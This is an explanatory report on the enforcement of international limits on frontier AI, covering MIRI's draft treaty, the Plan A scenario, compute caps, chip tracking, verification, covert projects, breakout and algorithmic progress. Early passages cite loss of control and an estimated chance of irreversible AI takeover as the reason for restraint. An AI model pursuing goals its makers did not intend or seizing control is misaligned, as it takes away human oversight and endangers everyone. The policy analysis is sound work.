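# Why international limits on frontier AI development are hard to enforce

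## What does it mean to restrain AI development by international agreement?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable AI systems for the sake of safety. A single company practises it when it holds back a model until it has finished testing. The most ambitious version is an agreement between rival states to keep frontier AI below some level of capability for several years.

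Advocates of such an agreement mostly fear that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in practically every field, before anyone knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intended. Researchers call that problem alignment, and they call the feared outcome loss of control. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes the most powerful AI that a developer has built so far from the most powerful AI that it could build safely. Safety research raises the safe limit, risk evaluation shows roughly where it lies, and capability restraint keeps the developer from crossing it in the meantime.

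People who think loss of control is science fiction will see no reason to accept limits on AI development, however well a treaty is designed. But anyone who grants that safety work might, in some realistic cases, need more time than a race allows has to say what should happen in those cases.

### What an agreement can take hold of

Progress in AI comes from computing power, algorithms and data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre AI chip. Algorithms include the design of a model, the method for training it and the code that keeps thousands of chips busy at once. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in these methods that lets a developer reach the same capability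 with less computing, or more capability with the same computing. Data is the material a model learns from, including human writing and code, and examples generated by other AI systems.

Outsiders can monitor some inputs to AI development far more easily than others. Advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, and mostly end up in huge data centers that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Algorithms are harder to track because they can be sent by email, and developers keep their best methods, code and training recipes secret, as these are among their most valuable assets. Data is just as easy to copy, and companies can stockpile it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, warns that companies under a pause might generate training data early and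 save it for later.

### Four jobs

Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, and states that he writes only for himself. In a 2026 essay on capability restraint he argues that any regime has to settle how it will handle four things at once:

1. stopping AI development that is too dangerous (red-lighting)
2. letting safety research continue
3. approving a further step of AI development once a developer has shown it to be safe enough (greenlighting)
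4. keeping harmless applications of AI available in the meantime

A treaty that only prohibited AI development would be much simpler to write, and some people want one. If alignment research on current kinds of AI is hopeless, or if it keeps turning up ways to make AI more capable, then continuing it wastes the pause or undermines it. Carlsmith doubts that a ban could hold for decades, though. Too many actors could build dangerous AI, governments change and leave treaties, and algorithmic research is hard to verify, meaning that one party can't easily gain justified confidence that another is keeping the agreement. If the ban will eventually fail, some alignment research should be done before it does. He also thinks states are less likely to sign a ban that has no exit and makes no allowance for useful products. He concedes that a simple global stop might be worth having at first, if further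 progress were dangerous enough.

Greenlighting requires a test. The usual candidate is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular step. Carlsmith expects developers to face this test again at each new level of capability, so he dislikes the popular picture of one long pause in which researchers solve alignment before everyone goes back to racing. The standard might also have to change, because holding out for a near-perfect safety case has greater downsides if projects outside the agreement are catching up.

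The jobs also interfere with one another. Safety researchers need capable models to study, and what they learn often helps to build more capable ones. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and thinks a regulator would find it very hard to tell them apart. Harmless uses are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. In a 2025 proposal that Carlsmith discusses, Anthony Aguirre hopes to keep most of AI's benefits by allowing "tool AI" while giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects this would sacrifice more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes.

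### One company, one country, rival states

A developer can restrain itself without an agreement. It can use its head start for safety work, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Neither achieves much if other developers keep going. A company with a six-month lead can spend at most six months on safety work before the others catch up, and if a company drops out, the developers still in the race continue to pose the danger.

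Governments can do more within their own borders. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could work the same way. A company would submit its safety case confidentially to officials with no stake in the race, and it could not legally take the next step until they approved it. Blunter rules would be quicker to set up. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation, for instance by requiring companies to spend all their computing on serving existing models to customers. A milder rule would reserve 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

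Foreign competition limits how strict domestic rules can be. The same proposals include a worked example with admittedly uncertain numbers. In it, going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. American regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China would lower the chance to around 40%. These figures are too uncertain to rely on, but people who find them even roughly plausible have an obvious reason to want more than domestic rules.

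Agreement between rival states is the hardest form of restraint to enforce because no authority has power over all the parties. A national government can make rules, search premises and prosecute at home, but no body can do that to the United States and China. Carlsmith is unsure the world should want one, since an authority with a global monopoly on force would itself be dangerous. The existing tools are much weaker. States have treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, export controls that some countries impose on others, and deterrence.

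The parties therefore have to police each other, and a state can cheat in two ways. It may run a covert project, an AI development effort hidden from the parties that verify the agreement. Or it may attempt a breakout, openly abandoning the agreement and rushing to develop what the agreement forbade. The lack of a neutral authority also undermines the aviation model, because the officials who examined a safety case would come from competing states, and each government would expect whatever it showed them to leak.

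Carlsmith leaves open the possibility of agreement. If the chance of catastrophe is high, each side may prefer to hold back as long as the other does. He guesses that a large coalition of states could enforce limits on computing well enough to be reasonably confident in them for at least a few years.

### Why years and not months

A pause of a few months might let a company finish its tests, but it would be too short to set up an international regime. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a halt as a global moratorium on frontier AI that lasts until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Nobody can say when that would be, because alignment is an open scientific problem.

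Waiting has a downside even if everyone complies, because it postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers to civilisation. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. For existential catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic from which civilisation never recovers, he uses a risk of 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would immediately eliminate both risks, an assumption generous to the case against waiting, another year of delay is worth it for people alive today if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For civilisation as a whole, the threshold is 0.1 points.

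A year of research that cut the danger from 20% to 18% would easily justify the delay, both for civilisation and for the people now living. A later year that cut it by only 0.3 percentage points would still be worth it for civilisation, but not for the people now living. So how fast the danger falls matters more than how high it starts. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive and finds that they would generally gain from a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial danger were 99%. Carlsmith gives weight to future generations and would accept a longer delay, though he too expects the first years to be the most valuable. This reasoning assumes that other risks stay constant. If AI tools spread the ability to make biological weapons in the meantime, waiting becomes more dangerous.

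Politics also limits how long an agreement can last. Alexander points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals for a few decades before lapsing, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips and better algorithms would also weaken an AI agreement over time. He concludes that the parties should plan to get what they want out of it within a decade or two.

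### The two most detailed designs

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the fifteen-article treaty would start as a deal between the United States and China. It would ban the development of superintelligence, cap training compute, require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips, and control research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification. The two countries would run the agreement by unanimous consent, and states could, as a last resort, use targeted force against a project trying to build what the treaty forbids.

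*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario intended as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, make much of the research public, and jointly raise a common ceiling on AI capability.

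The designs differ most over the approval of stronger systems. Under Plan A, the two countries keep approving them until they roughly match the best human minds, then pause at that level while the systems work on alignment. MIRI's draft permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, and its technical body could authorise specialised training runs for safety purposes. But lifting the draft's central ban would presumably require an amendment that both the United States and China accepted.

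### Where things stood in late November 2026

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI development. No treaty caps training compute, and neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will slow down. But during 2026, people in the industry have asked more openly for the means to slow down.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Futures Project says they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It uses "pacing" to mean control over when AI above a given capability level gets built. The signatories were asking for the ability to slow development, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

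Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators can report what a company is building, but letting them in does not oblige the company to stop. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

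The main development between governments is a dialogue that Washington announced on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit. Its first meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two sides differ on when the dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, while the American side described the November talks as the first. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue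 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The results so far are modest. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes still listed the talks as due in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

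Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that relies on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Even if one did, the agreement would cover how armies use AI but not how AI is developed.

MIRI sketched a staged path towards its treaty. Secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs come fairly early, and negotiations over verifiable limits start only after that. The alert channel covers part of the early stage, but neither government has announced any plan to notify the other of training runs.

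Washington has sent mixed signals about limiting AI. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi both want regulations. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His administration tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips the week of the summit, and Bessent insisted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

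## How would limits on computing power be enforced, and what do they miss?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, centres its proposals for regulating AI development on hardware because chips are easier to track than algorithms or data.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, describes how narrow the supply chain for AI chips is. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC has around 90% of the market for making the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China has an emerging supply chain, so production may become harder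 for outsiders to monitor.

Large data centres are also expensive and conspicuous. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, estimates that America's biggest technology companies spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in one year. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs transmission lines that are visible in satellite images. Even private researchers can track construction through satellite images and permits, as Epoch AI does in its public database, *AI data centers*.

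### What MIRI's draft would limit

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a little below what developers near the frontier were using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for example. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computing instead. They also set the cap low to leave some margin for better training methods.

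A developer would need permission for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to report the run in advance and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site, and training could not start until both had approved it in writing. The code could use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

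Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and anyone can download and copy many of them. The draft lets people run these models but bans training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

These limits can't be enforced unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Owners would still own their chips, and those who had to move them could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

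The choice of 16 comes largely from dividing the training cap by the speed of the hardware. In low-precision arithmetic, running at half its theoretical maximum, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes cheating on that scale impractical. Larger clusters get there much faster:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
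|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The registration targets start with the big clusters because those are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But the targets don't quite match the treaty's text. Article V gives countries 120 days to gather every covered cluster into declared facilities, while the implementation plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

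### Finding the chips

Each government would first order owners in its own country to declare their clusters, compare the declarations with sales records from chip designers and server makers, and send inspectors to anything suspicious. Other countries would want their own evidence, because a government could help its companies hide chips. They could study satellite images and electricity data, interview technicians and spot-check the sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough power to disguise a data centre.

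They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap annual production, so that neither stockpiled chips to use after leaving the agreement.

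Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for suspicious buildings because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. A developer violating an agreement might therefore not need a large building, but every chip it used would still have to leave a factory. Tracking chips from the factory does less to account for those that smugglers have already moved. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s have probably reached China.

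### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still have to work out what the chips are doing. The draft would let companies keep running existing models for customers (inference) but not train stronger ones. One way to enforce this is to limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still serve a model to customers, but it could not efficiently join a large training run.

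Compute accounting works like a financial audit. The operator declares which jobs its chips ran, and inspectors estimate the total amount of computing from power use or network traffic. They then re-run some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing, too few chip-hours remain for a secret training run.

The re-run jobs contain valuable code and data, so they should run on a computer that neither side can use to steal from the other. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. When a job first runs, hardware at the operator's site would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the data that does not reveal it. If the operator later gave the neutral centre different data, that data would not match the code.

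The distinction between training and inference has become less useful since MIRI wrote its draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence, so it mattered less what customers used them for. A year later, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development. Inspectors might confirm that chips are running only a permitted model and still not know whether the model is doing forbidden research.

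### Which checks are ready

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the other methods they review need years of research and development. One of the more promising is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. They think engineers could design and test a version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

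*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and kept the team small. The other layers use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around all of these technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

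Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are most hopeful about devices outside the chip, which might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and their makers would struggle to prove that they had no hidden purpose. The forecasts already allow for some unfavourable conditions, because they assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss.

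The three assessments agree, but they share authors. Aaron Scher worked on two of them and on the draft treaty, and Miles Brundage worked on two. But people more sceptical of a treaty see the same shortage of tools. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, thinks a US–China treaty is a non-starter. He says in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to check confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they still want the US government to speed up work on verification.

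MIRI's draft handles these problems crudely, by requiring owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors can't establish. Inspectors can confirm by looking that the chips are off, so a halt could begin before the better inspection tools exist. But the worse the tools are, the more ordinary AI services the world would lose, and the fewer governments would want to sign.

### Hidden data centres

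A state would not need many hidden chips to break the rules. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the training cap in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues stop being confident that a site would be found when it is about that small. In a year, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has shown that this would be enough to build superintelligence.

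Plan A treats covert projects as a smaller problem. It estimates that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. That estimate depends on the industry being very concentrated, and Scher and colleagues start from a similar picture. They fit a curve to data on AI supercomputers in which relatively few sites hold the vast majority of chips, and conclude that inspectors could register most of the world's stock quickly. The industry probably is highly concentrated, but a curve fitted to known sites can't reveal much about sites built to stay secret, and governments may not declare every data centre they could.

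The missing 1% matters more if the legal projects stop improving. Plan A lets them keep improving under supervision, so a covert project with far fewer chips would struggle to keep up. MIRI's draft would halt their progress, which would give a covert project time to overtake them. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If the world had, for illustration, ten million H100-equivalents, 1% would be 100,000, enough to pass the training cap in under three hours.

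The draft's main tool against hidden sites is the challenge inspection, which it borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the treaty's Executive Council. But the United States and China would run the council by consensus, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, but the other side would still have to decide how to respond without seeing inside the building.

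Hidden projects also need people to build and run them. The draft would void any contract that stops someone from reporting a violation, and it would require member states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers might be the best chance of exposing a site that satellites can't identify, but only if someone inside is willing to talk.

### Countries that never sign

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could work without every country joining. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, and would control sales of other advanced chips. Countries that joined could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, which would give most governments a strong reason to sign. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use.

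The case for enforcing limits through computing power looks persuasive for the next few years. The United States dominates data centre construction, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11% and Europe's at about 5%. Most other countries could not quickly build a rival chip industry.

The coalition would still need the Netherlands, because of ASML, and some arrangement with Taiwan, because of TSMC. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so having Taiwan sign as an ordinary member would be politically awkward. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could work for chip factories.

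The nuclear treaty has mostly worked, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. The world has lived with those exceptions, but MIRI thinks that even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with the present frontier in a couple of years. Export controls would slow that developer, but the smuggling of chips into China shows that such controls can fail badly. Under a treaty, China would presumably help enforce them, which would make smuggling harder. MIRI's argument therefore holds up as long as frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, but would be much weaker if that changed.

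### Breakout

Inspections can expose a secret project, but they can't stop a government that is willing to break the agreement openly. MIRI's draft lets countries keep their data centres so that people can go on using AI, but a country that abandoned the agreement would then have the machines ready. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and the factories might extend the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, but they decided that the benefits of existing AI were worth the added risk.

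The draft treaty would require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A government that intended to race ahead in AI development would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The draft's first enforcement measures also include sanctions, along with visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

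If those failed, members could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. One state could act alone on credible evidence, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. A country that had just broken the treaty would also be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

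Disabling chips remotely might avoid a military attack. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. But a hacker or a false alarm might trigger a kill switch, and a government planning its own breakout could use one to shut down its rival's clusters first. To guard against abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but if the accused country is one of those parties, it can block the shutdown.

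Plan A goes further and would deliberately create what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The group worries that chips would pile up while the deal lasted, so that if it collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Under the plan, the rivals would be able to destroy each other's new data centres, either with kill switches or because the buildings were in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada, where each could wreck the other's machines without killing anyone or attacking its homeland. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls the plan's measures against cheating "pretty far-out", and neither government seems likely to put its most valuable machines within easy reach of the other. A leader might also be quicker to order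 an attack if it would cause less bloodshed.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Even if every country signed and stayed in the agreement, and inspectors found every chip, AI could still become more capable, because the cap limits only how much computing goes into a model. Researchers would keep looking for ways to get more capability from 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. The technical body could lower the thresholds in response, but inspectors would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

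## How long could a limit hold while algorithms keep improving?

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the yearly gain could be anything from 1.8-fold to more than sixfold. At the central rate, two years after a cap of 10^24 FLOP came into force, a developer could keep to the cap and still build a model that would have taken seven or eight times as much compute at the start.

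### How researchers measure the gains

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from how much computing went into each model, how capable the model is and when it came out. One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least computing at each date, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit an equation that relates computing, capability and time across all the models.

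Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, describes the weaknesses of both methods in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Developers often don't publish how much computing they used, so a line may rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year. The equations can rest on bad assumptions instead. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate might therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated.

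Most of the newer estimates are higher than the 2024 one. In December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, ranging from twofold to 50-fold across model families. Two other approaches in the same paper gave tenfold and 20-fold. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

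Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho thinks much of the measured gain comes from better data. Developers now filter their training data heavily and use other models to write more of it. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year. But an agreement has to deal with every way of getting more from the same chips, so the broader estimates matter more here.

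### Catching up and getting ahead

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the computing needed to match a capability that some model already has. Its author, Aaron Scher, took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, drew a line through those that had reached it with the least computing. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the lines he trusted most was about 60-fold. For the following year he expected a gain of perhaps 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

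Developers behind the frontier, the highest capability anyone has reached, have help that the leader lacks. They can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and needed only 3% of the computing used to train the larger model. But distillation alone can't take a follower past the model it learns from.

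*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that advances at the frontier came mainly from training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while better techniques made the most difference below the frontier. If that is right, a covert project would close in on a paused leader quickly, then slow down once it had nobody to copy. The pause would make catching up easier, because the leader's models would stay in use but stop improving.

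### How soon a violator could draw level

Suppose the leading developer stops, and a violator trains in secret with a fraction *f* of the computing that went into the leader's last model. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, then after *t* years the violator's computing is worth *f* × *g*^*t* of the leader's. The violator draws level when that product reaches 1, which takes

T = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

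years. With a tenth of the computing and a sixfold yearly gain, T is 2.3 divided by 1.8, or about 1.3 years. The other estimates give very different answers:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years to draw level with 10% of the computing | Years with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 2.8x (halving every 8 months) | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded | 2.2 | 4.4 |
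| 6x | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10x | Anson Ho's guess, February 2026 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16x | MIRI, median line | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Finding nine-tenths of the violator's chips cuts *f* from 10% to 1%, which only doubles the time. Slowing the research so that the yearly gain fell from sixfold to about 2.4-fold would also double it.

A tenth of the leader's computing may not be a huge amount. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the leader's last model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 hidden H100s could do a tenth of that in a year, and inspectors might well miss a site of that size. The training run would lengthen the time in the table by up to a year.

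The formula makes violation look too easy in one respect, because it assumes the violator can use all its computing for a single training run. Developers use most of theirs for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A violator that needed the same share for experiments would have to hide ten times as many chips, or take its methods from other people.

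A violator that caught up would only reach the level the leader had when the pause began, not superintelligence, though everyone else would still be barred from advancing. That might be tolerable if the agreement came early, while the best models were still fairly safe, but much less so if the leader had stopped just short of something dangerous.

### Gains that need scale

The table assumes that a better method helps a small project as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The 2024 study implied that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years in small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that the innovations they didn't test contributed a further gain of less than tenfold.

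The study traces much of the missing gain to innovations that improve efficiency more as computing power grows. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the study's experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms exceeds 20,000-fold. At the scale of 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain in logarithmic terms, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware.

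If algorithmic progress came mostly from a few good ideas that help more as computing grows, a cap on computing would slow that progress too, which would help anyone trying to enforce a limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that they add nothing unless training compute increases, so under a cap AI would improve for a while and then stop.

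There are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 extends a trend across five orders of magnitude. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 is higher still, so a developer obeying it could already benefit greatly from the transformer. Ho also points out that AI improved a good deal over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains that more easily than scale does. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large scale because they expected computing to keep growing. A cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work on small machines.

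### Fewer people doing the research

A treaty that banned frontier research would slow algorithmic progress even if some researchers broke the rules. Most companies would stop funding the research, and most people would not risk prison to continue it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

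If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to research effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce a sixfold yearly gain to about 1.2-fold. A violator with 10% of the leader's computing power would then need 13 years to catch up instead of 1.3. The 13-year estimate is probably too optimistic, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's results, so losing nine-tenths of them would slow progress by less than nine-tenths. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, the violator would need about four years.

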